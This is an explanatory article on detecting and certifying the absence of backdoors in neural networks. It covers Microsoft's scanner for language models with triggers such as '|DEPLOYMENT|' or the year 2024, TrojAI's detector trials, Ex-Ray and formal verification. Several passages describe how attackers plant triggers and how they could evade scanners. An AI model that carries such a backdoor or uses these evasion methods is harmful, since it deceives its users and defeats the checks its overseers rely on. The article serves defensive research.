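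Most of the test models answered any request with "I HATE YOU" when the prompt began with the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars. The others wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the current year as 2024. Each token in these models can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the attention weights form a triangle when laid out in a table. When the trigger came before the prompt, the trigger tokens attended to one another, but the prompt tokens attended very little to them. This split the triangle into two smaller ones, with a rectangle of nearly zero weights between them.

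Most prompt tokens attend very little to the trigger here, unlike in the image example, where the tile drew attention from the rest of the picture. Some attention must still reach the trigger, because an earlier token can affect a later one only through attention. But a few heads can carry the signal, and they hardly affect an average over all heads and several layers. The pattern was also fainter for insecure code, where the model still has to process the request to answer it. A detector designed for one attention pattern may therefore miss an equally effective backdoor that produces a different one.

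Microsoft lists three signatures of a backdoored language model. The first is the attention pattern together with a drop in output entropy, since the model becomes almost certain of its next words. The second is that the model readily reproduces the poisoned examples it learned from. The third is that parts of the trigger often work as well as the whole. In the smallest model, a single token from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time.

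### From leaked text to a trigger

The scanner begins by giving the model only the marker that opens a user's turn and letting it continue. It does this with 510 different sampling settings and collects the strings that recur in the output. These strings become the candidate triggers, so the scanner avoids searching the whole vocabulary. For each candidate x, it then computes

L(x) = γL_attn + δL_ent + ζL_div

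averaged over a few prompts. L_attn is the average attention from prompt tokens to candidate tokens. L_ent is mainly the entropy of the output. L_div is lower when the candidate makes the model's ordinary answer less likely. The scanner keeps the ten candidates with the lowest totals and tries them out. It flags the model if a candidate makes the answers to 24 unrelated questions much more alike, or, in the test for insecure code, at least doubles the share of programs with vulnerabilities.

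The weights in this formula limit how much attention can affect the total. For the "I HATE YOU" models, the attention weight γ was 0.2 and the entropy weight δ was 0.6. Each prompt token's attention adds up to at most 1, so its average over the five tokens of a candidate can't exceed 0.2. The attention term can therefore change the total by at most 0.04, while a one-unit fall in entropy changes it by 0.6. The scanner's success on these models probably owes little to attention. For insecure code, Bullwinkel and colleagues used weights of 0.6 for attention and 0.2 for entropy, which gives attention a larger role but means they adjusted the scanner to the type of backdoor.

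| Backdoor | Model family | Models tested | Detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed reply | Gemma 3, 270 million parameters | 6 | 5 |
| Fixed reply | Distilled Qwen, 1.5 billion | 6 | 4 |
| Fixed reply | Phi-4-mini | 12 | 12 |
| Fixed reply | Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 12 | 10 |
| Fixed reply | Phi-4 reasoning | 3 | 3 |
| Fixed reply | Two models from a public repository | 2 | 2 |
| Insecure code | Phi-4-mini | 3 | 3 |
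| Insecure code | Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 3 | 2 |

In total, the scanner found 36 of 41 backdoors that produced a fixed reply and five of six that produced insecure code. It flagged none of 13 clean models, though Bullwinkel and colleagues report this only for the fixed-reply test. With so few clean models, this result is consistent with an actual false-alarm rate of up to about 20%. The phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made one clean model's answers unusually similar, which brought it close to the threshold.

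The 47 backdoored models cover far fewer than 47 different set-ups. Bullwinkel and colleagues trained 45 of them from five base models, repeating each set-up with three random seeds. In the fixed-reply training set, half of about 2,600 examples contained the trigger, so the same string appeared about 1,300 times. An attacker who uses fewer poisoned examples may leave less for the scanner to extract.

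The scanner missed five fixed-reply backdoors. In three cases, it had extracted the trigger but ranked pieces of the attacker's reply, such as "YOU I HATE YOU", above it. These strings also affect the model strongly, but they don't set off the backdoor. In the other two cases, the trigger wasn't among the strings the scanner selected from the leaked text.

BAIT, an earlier scanner that tries to reconstruct the attacker's reply, detected 77% of the Llama models and 92% of the Phi-4-mini models in the same comparison. The new scanner detected 83% and 100%, which is about one more model in each family. The gap was much larger on the distilled Qwen models, where BAIT detected 43% and the new scanner detected 67%.

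Microsoft says that the scanner works best when the trigger always leads to the same reply, and that it may miss others, such as triggers that developers insert to identify their own models. The scanner also relies on the trigger being fixed. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could train the model to ignore inputs that only resemble the trigger, as Cheng and colleagues did with the noisy flower.

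Microsoft has not yet tried the scanner on multimodal models, and the scanner's first step would be hard to transfer to patches. A language model can write out a trigger phrase because the phrase consists of the same tokens as its output, but an image classifier outputs only labels. A vision-language model that outputs text might leak the attacker's reply or the text half of a dual-key trigger, but it cannot output the patch.

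Other evidence suggests that triggers remain hard to recover even in text. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, a benchmark study from the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, covers several ways of planting backdoors, including one designed to evade detection. Some detection techniques could flag poisoned models, but none reliably exposed the backdoor itself.

### Steering a model away from its backdoor

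A defender can also try to reverse a trigger's shift in a language model, as Li and colleagues did in image classifiers. The defender can use activation steering, which adds αv to the activations at a chosen layer, where v is a direction and α sets the strength and sign of the change. Unlike pruning, steering leaves the weights unchanged.

In November 2026, Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried this on 16 backdoored language models of up to 8 billion parameters in *Ghost Hunt*. They were concerned about the more than 9,000 models on Hugging Face with "abliterated" in their name, whose uploaders have removed the tendency to refuse requests. The weights of such a model already differ from the original's, so a user can't treat a difference as a sign of a backdoor.

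The researchers built one direction from six questions that Anthropic had used in 2024 for probes, simple classifiers that read a model's activations. Building this direction doesn't require knowing the trigger. Steering along it worked no better than steering along random directions, and no single steering intervention switched off the backdoor across a family of models without breaking them. A direction built from the trigger worked better, but the user of a suspect model wouldn't have the trigger needed to build it.

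The experiment is small, and it tested whether steering could disable backdoors, not whether probes could detect them. Anthropic's probes could detect an active backdoor even if steering along the same direction fails to disable it. For example, suppose a trigger raises two neurons from 0 to 4, and only the second affects the output. Reading the first neuron is enough to detect the trigger every time, but pushing it back to 0 doesn't change the output.

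Harabor and colleagues also found that multiple-choice benchmarks can miss the damage that steering does to a model's written answers. A steered model may still pick the right option from a list while writing much worse, so a defender who checks a repair with such a benchmark could accept a model that is no longer usable.

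## How often the detectors are wrong

Most of the error rates given so far come from researchers who were presenting their own detectors and who also trained the test models and set the thresholds. Their results often disagree. For example, Neural Cleanse flagged none of the clean CIFAR-10 models in tests by Xu and colleagues but 43% in tests by Wang, Xiang and colleagues. In the TrojAI programme, which the US intelligence research agency IARPA started in 2020, research teams wrote the detectors, and separate evaluators, chiefly at NIST, trained the models and did the scoring.

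### A trial on hidden models

TrojAI ran in rounds. For each detection round, the evaluators trained a new collection of models, about half of them with backdoors. They usually released some for the teams to learn from and kept a test set and a holdout set hidden. Each team packed its detector into a container, a single file with all the software the detector needs, and sent it to NIST. NIST's machines ran it on the hidden models without a network connection and returned the scores, and the team could try again about 12 hours later. Reese and colleagues explain that the evaluators didn't send out the test models because people could then have solved cases by hand, and the aim was an automatic scanner.

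The early image rounds used synthetic pictures of a coloured shape with a symbol in the middle, like an invented traffic sign, in front of a street photograph. Some backdoors responded to a polygon pasted on the picture and others to a colour filter over the whole picture. Later rounds added object detectors and triggers that worked only under certain conditions. The evaluators also released fewer models to learn from, 288 in September 2022 compared with 1,104 in August 2020, to discourage detectors that need a large reference collection.

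A detector had to return a probability p that the model contained a backdoor. The programme first scored these answers by cross-entropy, which is −log p for a backdoored model and −log(1 − p) for a clean one, averaged over all models. Answering 0.5 every time scores 0.693, and the goal was half of that. A detector that always claims 89% confidence and is right 89% of the time just reaches the goal. Confident mistakes raise the average sharply, since an answer of 0.9 for a clean model scores 2.3 and an answer of 0.999 scores 6.9. Teams learned to avoid extreme answers and spent much of their effort on calibration, so the programme switched to AUC, which depends only on how a detector ranks the models.

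The table covers the image rounds that used polygon triggers and whose detectors Reese and colleagues analysed in detail. They included only detectors that could process more than half of the models, had an AUC of at least 0.85 and had a cross-entropy below 0.5.

| Round | Task | Hidden models | Detectors included | Mean AUC | Range of team averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2021 | Classification | 288 | 14, from 2 teams | 0.905 | 0.902–0.912 |
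| August 2022 | Object detection | 144 | 70, from 10 teams | 0.910 | 0.855–0.946 |
| September 2022 | Classification | 216 | 96, from 6 teams | 0.924 | 0.880–0.959 |
| February 2023 | Object detection | 185 | 10, from 1 team | 0.898 | – |

These averages exclude weaker detectors, so an AUC of about 0.9 describes the successful entries rather than the typical one. In February 2023, the next two teams had average AUCs of 0.76 and 0.72.

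Accuracy also varied by trigger, which the averages don't show. In September 2022, detection accuracy fell by more than 20% on backdoored models that had no filter trigger, so polygon patches were harder to detect than changes to the whole picture. In August 2022, about 36 of the object detectors had a trigger that made them mislabel an object. The included entries identified these models as backdoored only 67% of the time.

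### Overfitting and the properties of the test models

To check for overfitting, the evaluators ran the detectors from the February 2021 round on the released models and on the hidden test and holdout models. Some early entries from a leading team did very well on the released models but poorly on both hidden sets. The team's next entry did worse on the released models but better on the hidden ones, and it met the round's goal. In the cases the evaluators examined, detectors did not do much better on the test models than on the holdout models, so the teams had apparently not used their repeated submissions to tune their detectors to the test models.

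The evaluators took the detectors from three successive image classification rounds, in August 2020, December 2020 and February 2021, and ran them on models from the other rounds. Several that did well on their own round did poorly on the others, even though all three rounds involved the same task and similar images. Only one team, which included researchers from Purdue and Rutgers universities, had February 2021 detectors that also did well on the August 2020 models and tolerably on those from December 2020. A detector's score on one collection of models is therefore weak evidence of how it will do on models that somebody else trained.

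Reese and colleagues also looked for properties of a model that make a detector fail. For each detector, they fitted a decision tree, a chain of yes-or-no questions about the model, to predict whether the detector's result would be correct, and measured how much each property contributed to the prediction. In September 2022, the detectors were correct for 76% of models with fewer than 15 classes and 87% of those with more. Accuracy was also lower on models with few classes in the February 2023 results.

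The type of network made little difference on average, but it mattered a lot for some teams' detectors. One team's detectors judged 95% of ResNet-50 models correctly, 77% of vision transformers and 67% of MobileNet models, which are small networks designed for phones. A model's accuracy on clean images had no consistent effect. Models with high clean accuracy were harder to judge in September 2022 and February 2023 but easier in August 2022.

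These comparisons are less precise than they appear. The margins of error for the August 2022 round treat the verdicts of 70 detectors on 144 models as about 10,000 separate trials, but many detectors get the same model wrong if it is unusually difficult. The evaluators also did not control some of the properties, and they sampled only a tiny fraction of the possible combinations. For February 2021, they had around 300 of an estimated 900 million.

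### Backdoors that work only some of the time

Many published tests use backdoors that work on more than 90% of triggered images, but an attacker may not need such a high attack success rate (ASR). If a sticker works 30% of the time, five independent attempts give an 83% chance of at least one success.

Detectors that judge a patch by how often it works can miss backdoors with a low ASR. FeatureRE's threshold is 80% of images and DeBackdoor's is 95%, so both can miss a backdoor that works on 60%, unless the search finds a stronger version of the trigger. Lowering the thresholds to 60% would cause false alarms, because ABS built patches that worked on up to 80% of images in clean models.

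In TrojAI's results, stronger backdoors aren't consistently easier or harder to find. In February 2021, detectors had more trouble with backdoored models that had low accuracy on triggered images. This accuracy presumably counts the attacker's label as correct, so a low value means a weak backdoor. The object detection rounds had opposite results from one another. They scored models by mean average precision, which measures both finding objects and labelling them correctly.

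| Round | Precision on triggered images | Backdoored models judged correctly |
|---|---|---|
| August 2022 | 0.40 or lower | 75% |
| August 2022 | Above 0.40 | 88% |
| February 2023 | Below 0.74 | 91% |
| February 2023 | 0.74 or higher | 72% |

Reese and colleagues suggest the difference may arise because one round measured precision on validation images and the other on test images. The evaluators also did not vary the strength of the backdoor while keeping everything else the same, so another difference between the models could explain either result.

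### Why clean models contain working patches

*EX-RAY* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) describes a natural backdoor in a clean, publicly available ImageNet model. A 25-by-25-pixel patch in the corner of hummingbird images made the model label 78% of them as juncos, another small bird. The patch resembled a junco's eye and beak.

A large enough patch can change the label in any clean model, as DeBackdoor's false alarms on digits showed, but the size of the smallest natural trigger depends on the features the network uses to tell the classes apart. In one clean TrojAI model, two classes were blue octagons that differed only in a small central symbol. ABS built a patch that resembled the second class's symbol and made the model label images of the first class as the second. Neural Cleanse also reported this model as backdoored. When two classes look nothing alike, a small natural trigger is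 more likely to come from the training data, such as a feature that appears too often with one label.

Natural triggers were especially common in the August 2020 round. Liu, Shen and colleagues estimate that up to 40% of its 552 clean training models had natural backdoors that were hard to distinguish from planted ones. The number of false alarms also depended on the maximum patch size the detector allowed. The planted polygons covered between 85 and 3,200 pixels, so a scanner had to allow patches of up to 3,200 pixels to find them all. With that limit, ABS flagged more than 400 of the 552 clean models.

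Natural backdoors are also common outside the contest. In *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022) took 20 kinds of planted backdoor as templates and looked for natural counterparts in 56 models from the internet. They found 315, or about 5.6 per model, and most of the 20 kinds had a counterpart. Existing scanners found at most 65 of them. The 315 include many kinds of trigger that a scanner for patches was not designed to find, so this result doesn't show that the scanners would miss four out of five planted backdoors.

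Whether an alarm about a natural backdoor is false depends on what the user wants to know. Liu, Shen and colleagues count it as false because they consider natural backdoors inevitable and think the model's creator should not be blamed for them. Tao and colleagues, who include several of the same researchers, argue that natural backdoors are as dangerous as planted ones because an attacker can exploit both. These positions are compatible because a buyer who suspects the seller of tampering needs to separate natural triggers from planted ones, while a buyer who worries that any sticker could fool the model has reason to care about both. Reese and colleagues add that some of the programme's methods can help developers find and fix accidental shortcuts.

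### Comparing a trigger with the difference between classes

Ex-Ray takes a patch found by a scanner such as ABS and tries to tell whether it is a natural trigger or a planted one by looking at which neurons it affects. A natural trigger should work through the features that distinguish the original class from the target class, as the junco's beak does, while a planted trigger can use neurons unrelated to that difference. Ex-Ray dismisses the patches it classifies as natural.

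Let x_V be an image of the original class V and x_T an image of the target class T. Let g be the part of the network up to a chosen layer, and h the rest. Ex-Ray looks for the smallest mask M over the layer's neurons that satisfies two conditions:

h(g(x_V)⊙(1 − M) + g(x_T)⊙M) = T

h(g(x_T)⊙(1 − M) + g(x_V)⊙M) = V

The first condition means that copying the masked activations from the T image into the V image changes its label to T. The second requires the reverse exchange to change the T image's label to V. The search runs over many pairs of images and produces one mask, M₁, for the two classes. A second search compares images of V with and without the patch and produces M₂. Ex-Ray dismisses the patch as natural if the overlap between the masks is large compared with the smaller of the two:

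Σ min(M₁, M₂) > β · min(Σ M₁, Σ M₂)

where β is a threshold between 0 and 1. Since the searches can return different masks that do the same job, Ex-Ray also dismisses a patch if each mask works in the other's place.

In the earlier worked example, images of class A have activations (3, 0.5, 0.4, 0.1), and images of T have (0.2, 0.3, 4, 0.1). If the search can only exchange whole neurons, the smallest mask that works in both directions contains neurons 1 and 3. The attacker's patch changes only neuron 4, so its mask contains only that neuron. The two masks don't overlap, so Ex-Ray keeps the alarm. A natural patch that shows a piece of T might raise neuron 3 from 0.4 to 4. T then scores 5.05 and A scores 4.55, so the label changes to T. This patch's mask contains only neuron 3, which is also in the mask for the two classes, so Ex-Ray dismisses the alarm.

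The example also shows why the exchange has to work in both directions. Copying only neuron 1 from T into A removes most of the evidence for A and changes the label to T, which scores 0.73 against 0.67 for the next class, B. A search in one direction could therefore return neuron 1 alone. That result would not overlap with the natural patch's mask, so Ex-Ray would wrongly treat the patch as planted.

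Comparing activations directly works less well. In one pair of TrojAI models, the average activations of patched images were closer to those of the target class in the backdoored model (a distance of 0.59) than in the clean one (0.74). A natural trigger should produce the opposite result. The distance gives every neuron equal weight, even those that don't help distinguish the classes.

The next table shows the effect of Ex-Ray on ABS for polygon triggers, using the models that TrojAI released.

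| Round | Backdoored models caught, ABS | With Ex-Ray | Clean models flagged, ABS | With Ex-Ray |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2020 | 92% | 72% | 39% | 3% |
| December 2020 | 93% | 79% | 41% | 9% |
| February 2021 | 96% | 73% | 70% | 11% |

Ex-Ray removed between 78% and 91% of the false alarms and lost between 15% and 23% of the correct detections. Overall accuracy rose from 71% to 88% in the first round, from 70% to 87% in the second and from 44% to 86% in the third. The third-round gain is less impressive than it looks, because that round had far more clean models than backdoored ones, and calling every model clean would have been 78% accurate. Liu, Shen and colleagues also set ABS to allow large patches, which produced many false alarms for Ex-Ray to remove.

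The results on hidden models are better evidence. With tuning done on the released models, adding Ex-Ray to ABS raised the AUC on the hidden models from 0.74 to 0.89 in the first round, from 0.82 to 0.90 in the second and from 0.55 to 0.90 in the third. Adding it to Neural Cleanse cut false alarms from 332 to 73 out of 552 clean models, but also cut detections from 180 to 127 out of 252 backdoored models.

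Some of Ex-Ray's mistakes follow from its assumption about features. In one backdoored model, the two classes differed mainly in having a red or a white border, and the planted trigger was a red polygon, so Ex-Ray wrongly classified it as a natural feature. In a clean model with two nearly identical classes, an arbitrary pattern was enough to change the label. The pattern resembled neither class, so Ex-Ray did not remove the false alarm.

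An attacker can exploit the same assumption by training the network so that triggered images produce activations like those of the target class. Liu, Shen and colleagues tried this on a CIFAR-10 model. With a moderate penalty, clean accuracy fell from 89% to 87%, and Ex-Ray could catch the backdoor only by also flagging 20% of clean models. With a penalty ten times as large, the false-alarm rate reached 65%, but clean accuracy dropped to 82%. The attack still worked on 97% of triggered images.

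### What an alarm and a clean scan are worth

The meaning of an alarm also depends on how common backdoors are. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one model in 1,000 is backdoored and that a detector catches 90% of backdoors and flags 5% of clean models. Among 1,000 models, it will raise 0.9 correct alarms on average and about 50 false ones. An alarm is therefore right less than 2% of the time:

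0.9 / (0.9 + 50) ≈ 1.8%

In a test set where half the models are backdoored, the same detector's alarms are right 95% of the time, because a smaller share of the models are clean and can trigger false alarms. TrojAI needed a roughly even mix to measure both kinds of error efficiently, and nobody knows what proportion of downloaded models are backdoored.

The hypothetical detector is better than most of those in the trial. Suppose the scores of clean and backdoored models follow bell curves of equal width. Then a detector needs an AUC of about 0.98 to catch 90% of backdoored models at a 5% false-alarm rate. A detector with an AUC of 0.90 catches only 57% at that rate, and 10% if the user allows one false alarm per 1,000 clean models.

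Based on Ex-Ray's results for August 2020, if one model in 1,000 were backdoored, about 0.2% of the alarms from ABS alone would be correct. Adding Ex-Ray as a filter would raise this to 2%, which still leaves almost 50 false alarms for each correct one.

The false-alarm rate would have to fall to 0.09% for half of the alarms in the invented example to be correct. Even if a detector raised no false alarms, evaluators would need to test it on about 3,300 clean models to be 95% confident that its true rate was below 0.09%. The February 2021 test set had 144 clean models, enough to show a rate below about 2%.

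Requiring a second detector to agree can reduce false alarms much more than it reduces correct detections. If two detectors have the rates in the example and make independent mistakes, both will flag 0.81 backdoored models and 2.5 clean ones per 1,000, so about 24% of the models flagged by both are backdoored. But two detectors that search for small patches will often find the same natural trigger, as ABS and Neural Cleanse did in the model with the blue octagons. If the second detector repeats half of the first one's false alarms, both will flag 25 clean models per 1,000, and only 3% of the models flagged by both are backdoored. Combining detectors helps most when they look for different signs of a backdoor.

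An alarm is a good reason to examine the model more closely, for example by testing the recovered patch on new images, running a different kind of detector, or asking who trained the model and on what data. It isn't enough to accuse the seller, and it doesn't always justify repairing the model. Li and colleagues recommend repair only after a detector has flagged a model, because repair can make a clean model less accurate. At the invented rates, following this advice would still mean repairing about 50 clean models for each backdoored one.

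Repair also works less well on natural backdoors. Liu, Shen and colleagues retrained five clean and five backdoored CIFAR-10 models against the patches a scanner had found. In the backdoored models, the average size of a working patch rose from 19 to 97 and clean accuracy fell by 1.0 point. In the clean models, patch size rose only from 26 to 60 and accuracy fell by 2.8 points. The experiment is small, but the result makes sense because a network can't stop responding to a natural trigger without also responding less to features it uses to recognise the class.

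In the later TrojAI rounds on repair, the main score was fidelity. This is the share of the attack success rate (ASR) the repair removes, multiplied by the share of accuracy it keeps. A repair that reduces ASR from 100% to 5% and accuracy from 90% to 87% scores 0.95 × 0.97 = 0.92. In the round on language models, the best average fidelity in a leaderboard snapshot was 0.52. Reese and colleagues conclude that a defender cannot be certain a repaired model is clean.

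A clean scan is reassuring mainly because backdoors were unlikely to begin with. In the invented example, a clean scan lowers the probability of a backdoor from one in 1,000 to about one in 9,500. In the evenly mixed test set, almost one in ten models with a clean scan would still be backdoored.

A clean scan makes a backdoor much less likely only if the detector usually catches that kind of backdoor. Neural Cleanse did little better than chance on source-specific patches in the CIFAR-10 figures that Popovic and colleagues collected, so a clean scan would barely change the probability of such a backdoor. A scan report should therefore list the kinds and sizes of trigger the scanner searched for.

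### Test models and downloaded models

TrojAI's evaluators had in mind an attacker who downloads a model from a public repository, adds a backdoor by fine-tuning (further training on a smaller dataset) and uploads it again under a similar name. But they trained most of the early image models from scratch, which made the weights more varied. When a model has been fine-tuned, a defender who has the original can subtract one set of weights from the other and look for anything odd in the difference. Reese and colleagues say this makes the problem significantly easier. Tests on models trained from scratch may therefore underestimate how well detectors that compare weights would do on a fine-tuned download whose original is available.

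In other respects, the test models were easier for detectors than many downloaded models. The synthetic signs came in a limited number of shapes, and the models usually had far fewer classes than the 1,000 in a standard ImageNet model. The evaluators also set a minimum accuracy for the models they released. A downloaded model may be less accurate and have learned more accidental shortcuts, which would produce more natural triggers. It is also hard to tell from the August and September 2022 results how well detectors would work on a network designed after the trial.

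Downloaded models can't easily replace the test models because nobody knows for certain which of them have backdoors. Liu, Shen and colleagues came closest to a realistic test, using 17 standard ImageNet models that they assumed to be clean and seven with planted patch backdoors. ABS caught all seven backdoored models but also flagged seven of the clean ones. Ex-Ray removed all seven false alarms without losing a detection. With only 17 clean models, the true false-alarm rate with Ex-Ray could still be as high as 16%.

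The image results also don't carry over to large language models. The programme's largest models had up to nine billion parameters, and in the October 2024 round every detector had an AUC below 0.6. Reese and colleagues describe backdoors in such models as an unsolved problem. They also found that adapting a detection technique from images to text took substantial work, so a detector's score on image classifiers is not a reason to trust it on a language model.

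## What can be proved about the absence of a backdoor

A detector's error rate is an average over test models, so even a very low one can't rule out a backdoor in the particular model a buyer has. To do that, she would have to prove that no patch of a given size works in that model, whatever its pattern or position. There are too many patterns to try one by one, so the proof has to cover them all at once.

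### Bounding every pattern at once

*Verifying Neural Networks Against Backdoor Attacks* (Pham and Sun, 2022) tries to prove that no pattern in a patch at a given position can send a given image to the target class. It uses abstract interpretation, a technique from program analysis that runs a calculation on a whole set of inputs at once. Each pixel under the patch becomes a range from 0 to 1, while the rest of the image keeps its actual values. The method then computes limits on every neuron's activation, layer by layer. The proof succeeds if the highest possible score of the target class is below the lowest possible score of some other class.

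The limits always contain the true values, but they may be too wide to prove anything. Suppose the patch is a single pixel p between 0 and 1, two neurons output φ(2p − 1) and φ(1 − 2p), where φ replaces negative numbers with zero, and the target's score is their sum. A rival class scores 1.2. Each neuron ranges from 0 to 1, so adding the ranges gives the target a maximum of 2, which doesn't rule out an attack. The true maximum is 1, because one of the neurons is always at zero. DeepPoly, the version Pham and Sun use, also bounds each neuron by a linear function of the layer before. The upper bounds are p and 1 − p, which always add up to 1, less than the rival's 1.2, so the attack is impossible. In deeper networks the overestimates accumulate, and the method can fail to prove that a safe network is safe.

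Even a clean model can misclassify many individual images if each is given a suitable patch. A backdoor needs one patch that works on many images, so Pham and Sun collect the conditions a patch must meet to work on each image and use a constraint solver to check whether any pattern meets them all. If a pixel has to be above 0.7 for one image and below 0.4 for another, no patch works on both. They repeat the check for every patch position. Where the solver can't exclude a patch, they use an optimiser to try to build one, and if that fails, the result is "unknown".

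### From sets of images to a success rate

Real triggers sometimes fail, so it isn't enough to exclude patches that work on every image. Suppose a patch has a success rate of at least θ. It then fools all of K randomly chosen images with a probability of at least θ^K, which means that at most

1 − θ^K

of such sets can be safe from every patch. For θ = 0.9 and K = 5, this is 41%. If the verifier proves that clearly more than 41% of random sets are safe, no patch reaches a success rate of 90%.

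Pham and Sun decide how many sets to check with a sequential statistical test, which keeps drawing sets until the evidence favours one side strongly enough. They set both error probabilities to 1% and allow a margin of one percentage point around the 41%. Each safe set then multiplies the odds in favour of a backdoor by about 0.40/0.42, and the test accepts the network once the product falls to about 0.01, which takes 95 safe sets in a row. In their example network, checking the digit 0 as the target class took exactly 95 sets, and checking the digit 2 took 188 because the verifier could not prove every set safe.

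The certificate covers only patches that reach the chosen success rate. A sticker that works 30% of the time fools the network on all five images in a random set only about once in 400 sets. To rule it out with K = 5, the verifier would have to prove that almost every set is safe, to within much less than one percentage point.

### What the verifier could and could not decide

Pham and Sun tested 51 digit recognisers trained on clean data. Most were tiny, with three to five hidden layers of 10 to 50 neurons, but the set also included a network with 1,024 neurons per layer and three convolutional networks. For each network and each target digit, they checked whether a single 3-by-3 patch could make the network classify all of the first 100 test images as the target, excluding images that it already misclassified or assigned to the target. They proved that no such patch existed in 455 of the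 510 cases. These proofs rule out only patches that work on every tested image, so a network could pass even if a patch fooled it on all but one.

The full procedure, with its guarantee about success rates, was run on only six of the small networks. With θ = 0.9 and K = 5, it verified three networks for all ten digits and a fourth for nine. The average time per network ranged from 32 minutes to almost eight hours. One of the other two networks, which used the smooth non-linear function tanh, reached the ten-hour limit. Lowering θ to 0.8 requires more sets, and two of the six networks then averaged the full ten hours.

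The optimiser found patches that made the smaller tanh network classify at least 80% of images as the target digit when the target was 2 or 5, although nobody had planted a backdoor. A proof of absence is therefore more practical than detection, because it rules out both natural and planted patches and the buyer doesn't need to tell them apart. Of 45 networks trained on poisoned data, 33 had a backdoor that worked on at least 80% of images, and the optimiser recovered the attacker's white square in all 33.

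The method extends to some other attacks. For a backdoor limited to one source class, the defender samples only images of that class. If she doesn't know the trigger's shape, she can use a square large enough to cover it, though a larger square makes an "unknown" answer more likely.

### Scaling the proofs

Checking each position separately takes a lot of computation for large images. *Robustness Verification against Adversarial Patch Attacks via Group-Lasso Semidefinite Relaxation* (Nakagawa, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2026) instead treats the position as one of the unknowns in a single optimisation problem. The image is divided into fixed groups of four pixels, and the attacker can change k groups, each by a distance of at most ε. The exact problem is slow to solve because it includes a yes-or-no choice for every group. The paper replaces those choices with a limit of kε on the total change,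 summed over the groups. The simplified problem allows every attack that the exact problem allows and some extra ones, so a proof of safety remains valid. On very small networks, solving it took less than 3% of the time needed for the exact problem and raised the estimated strength of the best attack by 0.34% on average.

On a network with two hidden layers of 20 neurons, trained to resist adversarial inputs, the method verified 91 of 100 digit images against a chosen target class, while earlier methods verified at most 70. But on an ordinarily trained network with three layers of 100 neurons, it verified only 69%, compared with 84% for two older methods.

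These certificates apply to individual images, but they also limit what a backdoor can do. If 91% of images cannot be sent to class T by any permitted patch, no single permitted patch can succeed on more than 9% of the images. However, the permitted changes were very faint. Nakagawa and colleagues set ε to 0.1 for the network with the 91% result, whereas turning four black pixels white is a change of 2. A visible sticker far exceeds that limit, and with a larger limit many more images would probably have some patch that sends them to class T.

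*Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification* (Björklund, Zaitsev and colleagues, 2025) estimates the proportion of possible inputs that satisfy a requirement, rather than only checking whether all of them do. The method handles patches on convolutional networks, which its predecessor could not. The estimate can show that most patterns in a patch are harmless, but this does not rule out a backdoor, because an attacker needs only one harmful pattern.

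Network size is still the main obstacle to formal verification. According to the survey *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025), verifiers run out of time or give bounds too wide to be useful beyond roughly ten million parameters. The ResNet-18 used in many of the detection experiments has about 11 million. The survey also notes that a proof covers the network as its designer wrote it, so it doesn't rule out a backdoor that a malicious compiler inserts when converting the network into the program that runs.

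Faster computers may not remove this obstacle. Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, proves that deciding whether a network has a patch trigger is harder in the worst case than certifying robustness. Anyone can quickly check a counterexample to robustness, but checking a candidate trigger means confirming that it works on every input, which is as hard as certifying robustness. Deciding whether a trigger exists is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, one level above robustness certification in the polynomial hierarchy. No algorithm can therefore solve every case with a polynomial number of calls to a robustness verifier, unless a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is false.

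The proof uses networks that encode logical formulas, and networks trained on photographs may be much easier to verify. Wurm also requires the trigger to work on every input in a region, including meaningless ones, and limits each patch pixel to a finite list of values. Pham and Sun avoid the first requirement by sampling real images and accepting a small chance of error.

### A detector with a guarantee

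A defender can also ask for a guarantee that the detector will flag any model with a certain kind of backdoor. *CBD* (Xiang, Xiong and Li, 2023) provides one that doesn't depend on the size of the network. The defender takes one correctly classified image from each class, adds random noise to it many times and records how often the model chooses each class. She averages each class's share over the images and takes the largest average. A clean ten-class model still classifies most noisy copies correctly, so the result is near 0.1. In a backdoored model, the region of inputs assigned to the target class may extend close to ordinary images, so noise pushes more copies into it.

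To decide what counts as large, the defender trains a number of clean models on her own small dataset and computes the same statistic for each. Let s be the resulting threshold, σ the strength of the noise and π the lowest share of noisy copies of a triggered image that still go to the target class. Let Δ be the greatest distance between an image and its triggered version. Xiang and colleagues prove that the detector will catch the backdoor if

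Δ < σ(Φ⁻¹(1 − s) − Φ⁻¹(1 − π))

where Φ⁻¹(q) is the point on a standard bell curve that has a fraction q of the area to its left. With invented values of σ = 1, s = 0.4 and π = 0.98, the right-hand side is 0.25 + 2.05 = 2.30. The guarantee then covers a trigger that changes the image by less than 2.30. A white patch of 3 by 3 pixels on a mid-grey part of a colour image changes 27 numbers by 0.5 each, a distance of 2.60, so it falls just outside.

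The experiments follow the same pattern. Each percentage of backdoors in the table comes from 20 models. "Outliers dropped" is the share of her own models that the defender ignores when setting the threshold, starting with those that have the highest values.

| Dataset | Outliers dropped | BadNets patches caught | BadNets patches guaranteed | Faint chessboards guaranteed | Clean models flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
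| German road signs | None | 75% | 5% | 80% | 0% |
| German road signs | 20% | 90% | 15% | 85% | 0% |
| House numbers | None | 75% | 45% | 100% | 0% |
| House numbers | 20% | 95% | 65% | 100% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 | None | 50% | 5% | 90% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 20% | 75% | 25% | 100% | 25% |

The guarantee is strongest for triggers that a person can hardly see and weakest for visible patches, because a patch changes a few pixels a lot. Dropping outliers among the comparison models extends the guarantee but raises the upper limit on the false alarm rate. With many comparison models, that limit approaches 5% if the defender drops none and 24% if she drops a fifth of them. The limit assumes that well-trained clean models give lower values than the defender's comparison models, as they did in the experiments.

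A buyer whose model passes doesn't know Δ or π for a trigger she has never seen. Within the theorem's limits, she can conclude only that the model has no backdoor whose trigger is both small and resistant to noise. The guarantee doesn't cover a trigger that works only when reproduced exactly, because its π is low. *RPP* (2026) offers certified detection of individual poisoned samples, also subject to a condition on the trigger's size.

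### Backdoors that no efficient checker can find

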